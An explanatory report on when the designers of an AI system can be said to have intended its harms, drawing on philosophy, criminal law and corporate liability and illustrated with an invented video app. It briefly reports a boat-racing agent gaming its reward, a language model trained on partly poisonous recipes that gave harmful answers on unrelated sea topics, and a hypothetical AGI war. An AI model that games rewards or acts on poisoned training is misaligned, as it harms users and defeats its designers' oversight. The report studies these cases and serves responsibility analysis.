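# Judging Whether the Outcome of an AI System Was Intended

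## What it means to intend an outcome of a system that learns

A company releases an AI system. It knows from its own tests that the system will hurt some users, but it does not want them hurt. Did the company intend the harm?

Accident investigators, courts and safety teams all face some version of the question of whether an outcome was intended, and the answer can matter a great deal. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging when influence over people is unethical, gives the standard legal example that intent separates murder from manslaughter. It adds that most machine ethicists and policymakers seem to place moral responsibility for an autonomous system's acts on the humans who design or deploy it. The intention that matters is therefore at least mainly that of the designers or deployers.

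Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, was interviewed at a conference in San Francisco in October 2025. The Independent reported that the interviewer asked her whether society would accept a death that a robot may have caused if robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall. She thought it would. According to the Daily Dot, she also said that the company talks about "when" such a death will happen, not "whether", and plans for it. Waymo plainly does not want anyone to die, but it could hardly call such a death a surprise.

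Here, *designers* are the people and organisations who decide on a system's objective, training, tests and release. An *outcome* is an effect that building or running the system has on the world, described in a particular way.

### How a trained system comes about

The AI systems in this report learn from data, whereas a conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make large general-purpose systems of this kind.

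Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, sometimes an immense number of examples from across the internet. They also need an objective, which is a numerical score for how well the model does on each example. In the first stage of training, a language model's task is to predict the next word. The model is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. When it makes a mistake, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples.

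The first stage produces a base model with broad abilities and no particular job. In a second stage, the designers push it towards the behaviour they want. They may train it further on examples they have picked, or use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. The reward can come from human feedback or, in mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer is correct. Designers typically alternate this training with testing until the results satisfy them. They then build the model into a product with an interface and perhaps some filters, release it, watch what happens and update it. Different firms sometimes carry out different stages.

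Nobody in this process decides what the system will do for a given user on a given evening. Often the designers could not even say how it will do the task. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's research on its own model, Claude. The researchers, who had full access to the model, set out to show that Claude writes rhyming verse word by word, without planning ahead. They found instead that it had already chosen a word to end a line with before starting the line. When they suppressed the internal pattern for the planned word, "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit".

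Designers don't know everything a learning system might do, partly because there are too many possibilities to check. *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* (Wolf-Brenner, 2021) uses the example of a simulated mouse that learns to find food in a maze. If the mouse has three possible actions and takes ten steps, there are 3^10 = 59,049 sequences it might try. No designer reads through them, and there would be little point in using a learning system if someone had to. Such a system is useful partly because it may find a solution its designers had not thought of. Wolf-Brenner observes that it seems contradictory to search for a solution while already intending it.

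Designers can still intend some of what their systems do. They choose the objective, and they choose between versions after measuring each one's average behaviour in tests. A casino does not choose where the ball lands, but it can closely estimate what the roulette wheel will earn in a year.

### Intended or not, foreseen or not

Designers intend an outcome if they are trying to bring it about, and foresee it if they expect it. People expect many outcomes they aren't trying to bring about. Everyday speech tends to blur this distinction by treating an outcome as either meant or an accident (a word whose use for AI harms is itself disputed). A spam filter can illustrate the possible combinations of intent and foresight.

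| | Designers foresaw it | Designers did not foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Designers intended it | The filter blocks spam | Empty, or nearly so |
| Designers did not intend it | The filter also blocks some genuine mail, as the tests showed it would | The filter blocks all mail from a village that shares its name with a diet pill |

Most of the difficulty lies with the genuine mail: the harm that designers foresaw, did not want and went ahead with anyway.

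In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished two ways a consequence can be intentional. It is *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it helped cause the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional if the person thought it likely to follow from the act, but the prospect of it played no part in motivating them. His example is the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought of hitting the king, or saw no danger of it, the killing was unintentional. If he aimed at the stag, saw the king riding the same way, judged that he was as likely to kill the king as the stag, and shot anyway, the killing was obliquely intentional.

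Bentham also split direct intention in two. Tyrrel might have shot the king simply because he hated him, or in order to rob the body. In this report, the death in the first case is an *aim*, an outcome for whose sake someone acts (lawyers also say purpose, or direct intention). In the second case it is a *means*, an outcome someone brings about because it leads to their aim. Aims and means both count as intended. An outcome that is neither is a *side effect*, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Sorting real outcomes into these classes can be so hard that people have proposed formal tests for it.

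Bentham's category of oblique intention is wider than the modern one. An even chance of hitting the king was enough for him, whereas *oblique intention* now usually means bringing about a side effect that one foresees as practically certain. He also called it a kind of intention, so by his usage the blocked genuine mail would belong, or at least arguably belong, in the upper row of the table. The table puts it in the lower row because the designers were not aiming to block genuine mail. That placement reflects only their reasons and leaves open whether a court or a moral philosopher should treat them as if they had intended the outcome.

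The social sciences once had a clear word, "unanticipated", for the other distinction. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", a paper about why organised action so often has results that nobody expected. But by the 1968 edition of his book *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton was using "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, and so were many of his readers. "Unintended consequences" is now the standard phrase, and "unanticipated consequences" has nearly dropped out of use.

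Every unanticipated outcome is unintended, but some unintended outcomes are anticipated. A doctor who prescribes a drug may know that it causes nausea, not want the nausea, and weigh it against the cure. If the nausea is then called an "unintended consequence", a listener may well conclude that the doctor didn't foresee it, and so overlook the decision to accept it and whether that decision was a good one. Investigators of an unforeseen harm ask why nobody noticed it, but when the harm was foreseen, they should ask why people went ahead anyway.

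People who have made such decisions may find the confusion comfortable. The paper *Unintended by Design* argues that the phrase serves to dismiss ethical and political concerns in discussions of technology design. Wolf-Brenner raises the possibility that talk of AI systems violating their designers' intentions involves the same confusion.

The remaining cell, for outcomes that designers intended but did not foresee, is empty, although learning systems seem to supply candidates. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned the board game Go partly by reinforcement learning, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game surprised even its creators, and AlphaGo itself had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The designers wanted AlphaGo to win but had not imagined it winning this way. Wolf-Brenner says they arguably did not intend the move,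 which seems right, although it depends on how the move is described. They intended and expected AlphaGo to make moves that would help it win, but they neither intended nor expected a stone on that particular point, so the move doesn't fit the cell under either description.

Every intended outcome is also foreseen only if "foreseen" means *considered possible* rather than *thought likely*. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) retells a case from the legal literature about an assassin who fires from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If he hits his target, he intended to, even though he thought it unlikely.

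### Four grades of fault

Criminal lawyers draw finer distinctions. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes, recognises four guilty states of mind. It comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wrote it mainly for legislatures, hoping they would drop older terms such as "maliciously" that had no fixed meaning. A roofer stripping old tiles above a lane can illustrate all four states of mind, from most to least blameworthy. In each version, a tile dents a parked car.

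The roofer acts with *purpose* if denting the car is his "conscious object", for example because he dislikes its owner and aims at the car. He acts with *knowledge* if he is aware that the dent is practically certain. Suppose he has nothing against the car and has seen it directly below, but pushes the whole heap of tiles over the edge because that is the quickest way to clear the roof.

*Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The roofer is reckless if he knows that people often park in the lane and throws the tiles down without looking. *Negligence* means being unaware of such a risk when the failure to notice it is itself a gross departure from reasonable care. The roofer is negligent if it never occurs to him that a car might be in the lane, though any sensible roofer would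 have checked.

Only purpose belongs in the upper row of the table. Knowledge and recklessness both belong in the cell for foreseen side effects, and they differ mostly in how probable the harm looked. Negligence belongs with the unforeseen side effects, as do harms that no reasonable person would have foreseen and that involve no fault.

In the Code, "intentionally" means only "purposely", so the roofer who pushes the heap over the edge dents the car knowingly but not intentionally. Ashton matches direct intention to purpose and oblique intention roughly to knowledge. Proof of a higher grade also satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so if an offence requires recklessness, proof of knowledge or purpose is enough. If the law defining an offence specifies no grade, the prosecution must show at least recklessness, not just negligence.

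Ordinary people find the four grades of mens rea harder to apply than the definitions suggest. *The Language of Mens Rea*, an experimental study of how jurors understand the grades, describes earlier tests in which subjects had great difficulty distinguishing some of them, especially recklessness. This is a problem for AI cases, because many disputes will be about risks that somebody knew about and took anyway.

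### The video app

Recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next, already raise these questions. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) concerns features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and a highly personalised recommender. In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users, and disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spend on the app at night. A later preliminary finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, concerns the recommender's "rabbit hole effect". The complaint about addictive design is that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk, which the Commission can establish without showing that anyone at the company wanted the harm.

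Outsiders rarely see all the figures behind a real case, so the video app and its numbers are invented. The app has 50 million users and a recommender system that the designers train to maximise the minutes people spend watching. The designers choose between two versions and release version B.

| Per user, per day | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 60 | 66 |
| Extra minutes, all after midnight | none | 6 |
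| Revenue, at 0.1 units a minute | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Extra running cost | none | 0.2 |
| Revenue less extra cost | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Version B also gives 1 user in 1,000 a serious sleep problem that they would not have had with version A.

Across all users, version B brings in 20 million units more a day after its extra cost, and 50,000 people end up with a serious sleep problem. Nobody at the company wants them to sleep badly. The recommender came to increase late-night viewing through training, not because a programmer wrote a rule about midnight. An investigator would have to find out how many of these figures the designers had when they chose version B, and what they were trying to achieve. The release has several outcomes (more money, more viewing, more viewing after midnight, and 50,000 people with a serious sleep problem), and the designers may not have had the same attitude to each.

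## Deciding which outcome and whose intention is in question

The question of whether the video app's designers "intended what happened" is too vague, because the release of version B had several outcomes and the designers include an engineer, a product manager and a board. The board could have intended the revenue, for example, without the engineer intending the sleep problem. The investigator therefore has to start by choosing one description of the outcome and naming the person or body whose intention is in question.

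### One act under many descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, where "Why?" is a request for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully answer, "I didn't know I was doing that."

*Anscombe's Intention*, a God and the Good Life teaching essay that quotes her book at length, includes her example of a man sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. These all describe one act, which can be intentional under one description and not under another. If he doesn't know that the plank belongs to Smith, he intentionally saws a plank but doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* uses the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same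 blow, unintentionally struck his father.

Releasing version B "raised watch time" and, in some household, "kept a child awake". If someone asks the product manager why she raised watch time, she can give a reason. If someone asks why she kept a child awake, she may say she didn't know she was doing so. Anscombe points out that this answer is a claim and could be a lie.

A company can escape blame by describing an outcome too vaguely or too narrowly. "We increased engagement" leaves out the harm. "We kept this particular girl awake on the night of 3 March" includes the harm, but nobody at the company had heard of her, so nobody intended it. A useful description lies between the two, such as "we gave some users a serious sleep problem". This includes the harm people are complaining about and is general enough that a designer could have known about it in advance.

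A person can know that a description fits what he is doing without acting for the sake of it. In an example of Anscombe's, a man pumps water into the supply of a house after being told that someone has poisoned the source. He may be moving his arm in order to pump, pumping in order to fill the supply, and filling the supply in order to poison the people inside. Each description gives his intention in doing the thing before it. But Anscombe also imagines him saying that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. This answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so it isn't among the answers by which she defines intentional action. She then asks whether a man can determine what he intends just by saying what it is. The same question arises about an engineer who says "I was only asked to raise watch time."

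### Hilbert's five layers

Deciding whose intention is in question is harder with AI because so many people contribute to what a system does. In a PNAS Perspective article, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes a way to sort these contributors. American courts have begun to hold AI and social media companies liable on several legal grounds, in cases such as K.G.M. v. Meta, and Hilbert thinks one principle underlies all of these grounds.

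Hilbert first argues that somebody has to choose an objective function before any learning can happen, and goes through the main kinds of machine learning to show that this holds for each. Even in unsupervised learning, where nobody labels the data, a researcher decides what the system should optimise. Other people then make deliberate choices at each later stage, so Hilbert calls every output "a composite of layered human intents".

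| Layer | Who acts | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investors, developer | What the system optimises |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developer | Data, architecture, human feedback |
| 2. Deployment | Provider or deployer | Purpose, audience, standing instructions, safeguards |
| 3. Use | User | Prompts, including deliberate misuse |
| 4. Duty of care | User, operator | Whether to watch for harm after release and act on it |

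Responsibility depends on how specifically each actor intended the output, and on what the actor knew or should have known. Hilbert explains this with dice. Someone who makes a one-sided die, in effect a perfectly loaded die, knows which face will come up and intends that result. Someone who makes a fair six-sided die has chosen the odds but no particular throw. This maker intended the design, and is at most reckless or negligent about any specific harmful throw, depending on how foreseeable it was. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. The company chose the process that made some words more likely than others, but it did not pick the words that a given user received.

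Suppose a fair die does damage only when the same number comes up five times in a row. Hilbert suggests that a clear warning might then be enough to shift responsibility from the maker to the person throwing. He puts the chance of damage at 0.01%, which is about right for one specific number, such as five sixes (1 in 7,776). The chance for any number is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%, because only the last four throws have to match the first.

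Either figure sounds negligible for one customer. But if 50 million people each throw the die five times, about 38,600 of them will suffer the damage. Under the description "this customer was hurt", the maker took a small risk. Under "some customers were hurt", the maker was practically certain, and practical certainty is the mark of knowledge in the Model Penal Code, a grade above the recklessness or negligence that Hilbert assigns. So the grade depends on the description, and an investigator who skips that step can get either answer. (Whether statistical knowledge of this sort should count as knowledge in law is a further dispute.)

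To apply the scheme, Hilbert asks three questions about the party at each layer. Can the intention be attributed to that party, and under what description? Did the party's choices cause the harm, and was the harm foreseeable? How much of the responsibility does the party bear? In one example, a user writes a prompt about a school shooting and then asks for a school's map and nearby gun shops, and a chatbot carries out the web searches. If the deployer removed the chatbot's memory between turns and released it without safeguards, responsibility moves from the developer of the underlying model to the deployer.

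Hilbert maintains that the chain of human choices never breaks in existing systems. It gets longer when one model generates the reward signal for another, but somebody still set up the supervising model. The chain would break only if a system replaced its own objective with one that did not derive from any human input. Hilbert's account therefore does not depend on whether an AI has intentions of its own.

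Hilbert discloses giving expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and thanks a lawyer whose centre represents people suing the companies. The article leans towards plaintiffs, though not on every point. For example, Hilbert accepts that developers who publish a model openly could pass much of the responsibility to deployers and users by giving adequate warnings.

### From intentional steps to an intended outcome

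Hilbert seems right that somebody always chooses the objective, and "the algorithm did it" is a poor excuse. But even if every design step was intentional, nobody may have intended the outcome, just as a driver can choose every turn and still get lost by accident.

Even if someone foresaw an outcome, it does not follow that they intended it. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* describes a terrorist who plants a bomb to damage property. She may be as sure of causing a death as someone who intends to kill, but she does not intend the death, because her action will not have failed if nobody dies. One can accept that she does not intend it and still think her as wicked as a murderer.

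Hilbert mostly avoids the fallacy. He writes that hardly anyone intends the harmful output, and that liability requires only deliberate decisions that made this *category* of output a foreseeable risk. But at one point he supports his case with Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to pretend you do not intend the means you take to your end. Her remark is about means, and a teenager's death is not normally a chatbot company's means of making money. Anscombe held a different view of side effects. In "Mr. Truman's Degree", a pamphlet that God and the Good Life excerpts, she called the bombing of Hiroshima murder because it killed innocent people as a means to an end. She also wrote that attacking munitions factories as carefully as possible is not murder, even though it is certain to kill some innocent people, but that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities" makes it murder. Her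 view would not excuse careless designers, but she did not think that foreseeing a harm amounts to intending it.

Hilbert's argument depends mostly on foreseeability. An unbroken chain of human choices leads to every output, whether helpful, harmful or freakish, just as one leads to every toaster fire, so the chain alone can't show which harms designers should answer for. Hilbert decides this by asking what each party knew or should have known about the rare outcomes, and an investigator could ask that without using the word "intention".

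The argument does establish that where a kind of harm was foreseeable, there will normally be people whose deliberate choices created the risk, and the layers are a good list of places to look for them. Whether those people wanted the harm, used it or merely put up with it is a separate question, as is whether the harm was foreseeable.

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of action. Her example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. The program may set its own sub-goals, but they serve a goal that people gave it, which is to get patients to seek help. If it fails, responsibility falls on the designers and programmers, and possibly on the clinicians who thought it suitable for that patient. The designers intended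 the program's tendency to overestimate, but it is much less clear that they intended a particular false alarm.

### Can a company intend what no employee intends?

List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that some organisations literally have intentions, so "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" could be true of the company itself and not just of its managers. He argues that if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has that property, and social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents that have beliefs and pursue goals. He developed this view with Philip Pettit, and both followed Peter French, who argued in the 1980s that a corporation can form intentions through its internal decision structure, the roles and rules that turn many people's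 contributions into a company decision. A crowd of pedestrians has no such structure, so it has no intentions of its own.

A group with a decision structure can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) illustrates this with three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid.

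| Condition | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He did the act | met | met | not met | met |
| The contract prohibited it | met | not met | met | met |
| The contract was valid | not met | met | met | met |
| Judge's own verdict | not liable | not liable | not liable | not liable |

If the court votes on each of the three conditions and derives its verdict from the results, it finds the defendant liable, though no judge thinks he is.

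A committee at the video app could release version B in the same way. Suppose the rules call for release if the new version raises revenue, is legal and has drawn few complaints. Each member thinks that just one condition fails, and each has a different one in mind. The company then decides to release a version that every member would have held back. In List's terms, it now has an intention that none of them shares, but that intention is to release version B. The committee never voted on whether to spoil people's sleep, and we can explain the company's decision without ascribing that goal to it. Group agency therefore allows a company to have intentions without implying that it intends every harm it causes.

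American criminal courts are more cautious than List. Their usual rule is *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), which makes a company responsible for what an employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) explains that prosecutors using this rule must prove that at least one employee had the guilty state of mind. In its example, one employee certifies to a government agency that there is no conflict of interest, while a colleague knows of a conflict but not of the certificate. The company has made a false statement even though neither employee lied.

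In such cases, prosecutors have sometimes relied on the *collective knowledge* doctrine, which treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The bank had failed to report a customer who used several checks at once to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all", and the appeals court approved this instruction.

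Besides knowledge, a conviction required a wilful failure to report. The judge said the jury could find wilfulness either in an individual employee or in "flagrant organizational indifference" on the part of the bank. The second comes close to a state of mind that the company has but no employee does. There was also evidence against one employee, a head teller who knew that the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because the man was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues, who write from the side of corporate defendants, read the ruling as resting on the evidence against her, but the appeals court also said that the jury could have found flagrant indifference.

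Courts combine employees' knowledge to decide what a company knew, but they have mostly refused to combine employees' intentions in the same way. Nyquist and colleagues cite a 1990 ruling that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". In the prosecution of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, the government told a grand jury that the company could act wilfully through its employees taken together, but the trial judge told the jury that it needed to find a particular employee who had acted wilfully. Courts are less forgiving of a company that deliberately divides knowledge so that nobody has all of it. The Justice Department has also been moving away from the collective knowledge doctrine. In June 2025 Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, told a conference that prosecutors should focus on the misconduct of individuals "rather than collective knowledge theories".

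Critics think that even pooling knowledge goes too far. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, imagines a tax preparation firm where one employee files a return without knowing that it contains false information, while a colleague who does know is home sick. A court that read the doctrine broadly could convict the firm. Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, objects that courts apply the same doctrine to every corporation, although knowledge works differently in firms of different sizes and industries.

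Elliott proposes that courts ask whether a firm's internal controls could take in the information the law required it to act on, instead of looking for a corporate mind. He says the Bank of New England's controls could not, because they caught only single transactions above $10,000. The court's opinion suggests otherwise, since head tellers had been instructed in an internal memo to add multiple transactions together. Still, Elliott's approach looks like a good one for AI companies, because an investigator can find out whether test results about harm could reach the people who decided on the release much more easily than what "the company" was thinking.

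### The responsibility gap

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An official inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy, but, as List recounts, no one was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. This is an example of the *problem of many hands*, in which many people contribute a little to a disaster and their individual shares of blame add up to far less than the whole.

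The same problem arises when several companies contribute to an AI system. One may supply the data, another train the base model, a third fine-tune it and a fourth deploy it. Hilbert lists this as one of four gaps in his framework. He suggests borrowing from American law on polluted sites, which holds each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, even when only one person makes them. We hold people responsible for a machine when they can control it and predict what it will do. The maker of a machine that keeps learning cannot fully do either. Matthias thought it would therefore be unjust to blame the maker for what the machine does, and that the machine could not take the blame either. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

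*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) describes a similar failure for AI agents. Developers may lack the state of mind that the law requires, users may be too far from the decisions, and the system cannot bear legal duties. This is compatible with Hilbert's unbroken chain, because every link can be a deliberate human choice without anyone along the chain having the purpose or knowledge that a given offence requires. Chiappetta and Mahari propose scoring how far a system behaves like an intentional agent, using traits such as foresight and persistence, and increasing human oversight as the score rises. They have not yet validated the measure.

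Other philosophers want to fill the gap in advance. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers had built them to function as moral agents, or if some person or company had agreed to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that the demand for moral machines is too onerous. He adds that agreements to transfer liability work only by applying norms about group responsibility that we already have reason to accept, so if he is right, we need no special norms for AI here.

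Some apparent gaps in responsibility may not need filling. List describes a freak stampede in a town centre where nobody was careless and there is no responsibility to assign. He also warns against inferring that a group must be responsible just because it would be unfortunate if nobody were.

Matthias's argument is strongest when the outcome is described narrowly. The maker of a learning system often cannot predict that it will do a particular thing to a particular person on a given day. But the maker may well be able to predict the kind of thing it will do, as the dice maker can, and under that broader description much of the responsibility gap closes. The gap remains for kinds of harm that no careful designer would have thought of. Even when nobody *intended* a harm, which is quite common, someone may still have been reckless or negligent.

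### The engineer, the product manager and the board

For the video app, suppose that the people involved knew the following when the company released version B.

| | What they did on purpose | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Trained both versions to maximise minutes watched | A survey linked version B to a serious sleep problem in 1 user in 1,000 | Which version the company would release |
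| Product manager | Chose version B | It added 6 minutes per user a day, all after midnight | The survey result |
| Board | Set a revenue target and approved the release | It would bring in 6.4 units per user a day instead of 6.0 | The survey result and the hours of viewing |

On these facts, no individual knew that the company was about to give 50,000 people a serious sleep problem. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company did know, because its employees together had all the relevant information. But most American courts would not combine what those employees knew to find that the company intended the outcome.

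If the product manager had read the survey, one person would have known of the outcome under the relevant description, and a court could attribute her knowledge to the company in the ordinary way. If she had also told the engineer to keep the survey out of the board's papers, she would have caused the board's ignorance, and the company could hardly plead that one part of it did not know what another was doing.

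Hilbert's layers are stages of work, so they don't separate these three people. The same company occupies layers 0, 1 and 2 and much of layer 4. List's division of roles within a group is more helpful here. The product manager enacted the decision, and the board authorised it. List also includes a role for whoever designed the organisation. In the case where nobody saw the whole picture, the person most worth questioning may be the one who set up the organisation so that survey results never reached the people choosing between versions.

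The board is like Anscombe's man who directs a project without seeing it. He knows what is being done because he ordered it, provided that people carry out his orders. The board ordered more revenue, so "raising revenue" is the description under which it most clearly acted intentionally. Asking "Why?" at each level gives consistent answers. The engineer trained the system to increase minutes watched because the manager wanted longer viewing, and the manager wanted longer viewing because the board wanted revenue. No one would answer "to give people a serious sleep problem." It is harder to say whether viewing after midnight was intended, since all the extra minutes fell then and the extra money came from those minutes.

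## Comparing the outcome with an incomplete specification

The video app's engineer trained the recommender to maximise minutes watched, an objective that includes nothing about midnight or sleep. That omission is weak evidence of what the company intended. A critic might conclude from it that the company did not care about sleep, while the company might cite it to argue that it never set out to affect anyone's sleep.

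A *specification* is any statement of what a system should do, such as an objective function, training examples, instructions or written rules. Because it dates from before the harm, it is often better evidence of what the designers intended than their later recollections. But every specification is incomplete, because it doesn't settle what should happen in some situations the system will meet. An outcome can match the specification, conflict with it or be something it doesn't cover, and most of the hard cases are of the last kind.

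### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

In 2018 Ortega, Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind distinguished three specifications of an AI system. The *ideal specification* describes the system the designers wish for. The *design specification* is the one they use to build it, such as the reward in reinforcement learning. The *revealed specification* is the one that best describes what the finished system does.

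OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the designers did not anticipate that the boat could score highly by spinning in circles around targets and never finishing the race. They wanted the boat to race well. Its behavior was consistent with the reward they specified, so the mistake was in how they translated their goal into a reward.

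A system can also depart from its blueprint. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The training data covered only recipes, yet the model also gave some harmful answers to questions on other topics when they were related to the sea. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The researchers included the poisonous recipes deliberately, but the data contained no bad advice for people bored on fishing trips. A designer who tested only questions unrelated to the sea would have thought the model was fine, so the revealed specification can be hard to establish too.

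*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that two gaps are normal: a trained system does not fully satisfy the objective its designers train it on, and that objective is at best a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of what they care about.

An investigator should find out whether the harm arose because the objective differed from what the designers wanted or because the system's behaviour differed from the objective. In the first case, the investigator can ask why the designers chose that objective and what else they considered. In the second, the objective is poor evidence of whether they intended the outcome, and it is more useful to ask which tests they ran. If there was no mismatch, the designers probably got what they wanted.

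Nobody can inspect the ideal specification. A company whose product has hurt people can always describe its wishes in a way that excludes the harm, so the investigator has to reconstruct those wishes from other evidence, such as early plans, the versions the designers rejected, and what the designers did when they learned of the result.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one that affected millions of people. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients qualified automatically if they scored in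 the 97th percentile or above, and at the 97th percentile Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. It also reports that Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, but would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

The health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the designers had trained the algorithm to predict who would cost the most. It did this well for both Black and White patients, who went on to cost about the same at any given score. But Black patients tended to receive less treatment, so a Black patient who cost $5,000 was on average sicker than a White patient who cost the same. The algorithm's behaviour closely matched its design, and the disparity came from using cost as a proxy for need.

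This is not good evidence that anyone intended the disparity. Sicker patients tend to cost more, and other algorithms of this type also predicted cost. Obermeyer and his co-authors thought the bias was pernicious partly because it could arise from reasonable choices. They took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on data from more than 3.5 million patients and helped develop a measure that combined predicted cost with predicted illness. Chicago Booth says the new measure reduced the bias by 86%, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%.

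The manufacturer's response suggests that it would have rejected the disparity if someone had pointed it out beforehand. This evidence is limited, because most companies would want to be seen fixing a fault like this once researchers had found it. Keeping the fault after learning of it would be stronger evidence that a company accepted the outcome. A designer who chose cost as the measure today would have less excuse. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that could identify the biased measure from a sample of only 1,024 patients.

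### Intentions have gaps too

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, writes that intentions are "perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications". He doubts that designers know exactly what they want and merely fail to write it all down. His remark appears in the comments under *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), a post about the language people use for existential risk from AI ("x-risk", roughly the risk of human extinction).

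Krueger does not develop the remark, but it seems largely right. The video app's product manager wanted people to watch for longer, but she probably had no figure in mind for how many minutes after midnight would be too many. If so, nothing about her state of mind settles whether six extra minutes went against her intention, and even a truthful account from her would not answer the question.

An outcome that designers were not trying to produce can therefore fall into at least three categories. The designers may have *ruled it out*, as a company does if it considers showing violent videos to children and decides against it. They may never have considered it but *would have rejected it if asked*, which is probably true of the health algorithm's manufacturer. Or they may have had *no view*, so asking them would prompt them to form an opinion rather than report one.

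If the designers had ruled the outcome out, it went against their intention, and the investigator can turn to why their precautions failed. If they hadn't considered it but would have rejected it, it was also unintended, though they may be to blame for not thinking of it. If they had no view on it, it was unintended only in the sense that nobody was aiming at it, and it would be misleading to say that it was contrary to what they wanted.

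The wording of the imaginary question can change the answer. If someone had asked the app's board whether it wanted 50,000 people to have a serious sleep problem, it would surely have said no. But to prevent this by keeping version A, the company would have given up 20 million units a day, or 400 for each person spared. It is much less clear that the board would have agreed to that. A fair version of the question has to include this loss, because the designers would have had to accept it.

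### Two countries at war

Krueger was replying to an example from Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher. In it, two countries fight a war using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and humanity dies out in the crossfire. Krueger said it would be odd to claim that the designers of these systems had intended that.

Byrnes then filled in the details. The generals in Country A want their AGI to help them win, even if this means killing people in Country B and innocent bystanders. The generals in Country B want the same against Country A, and between them the two AGIs kill everyone.

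| Outcome | Country A's generals | Country B's generals |
|---|---|---|
| People in Country B die | Accepted it as part of winning | Wanted to prevent it |
| People in Country A die | Wanted to prevent it | Accepted it as part of winning |
| Nobody survives | Would have rejected it if asked | Would have rejected it if asked |

Each side was prepared to bring about part of this outcome, but not all of it. An investigator who compared each AGI's behaviour with its own generals' wishes might find no fault in either. So a system can do what its designers wanted even when no designer wanted the overall outcome. Each specification failed to account for what the other side's system would do.

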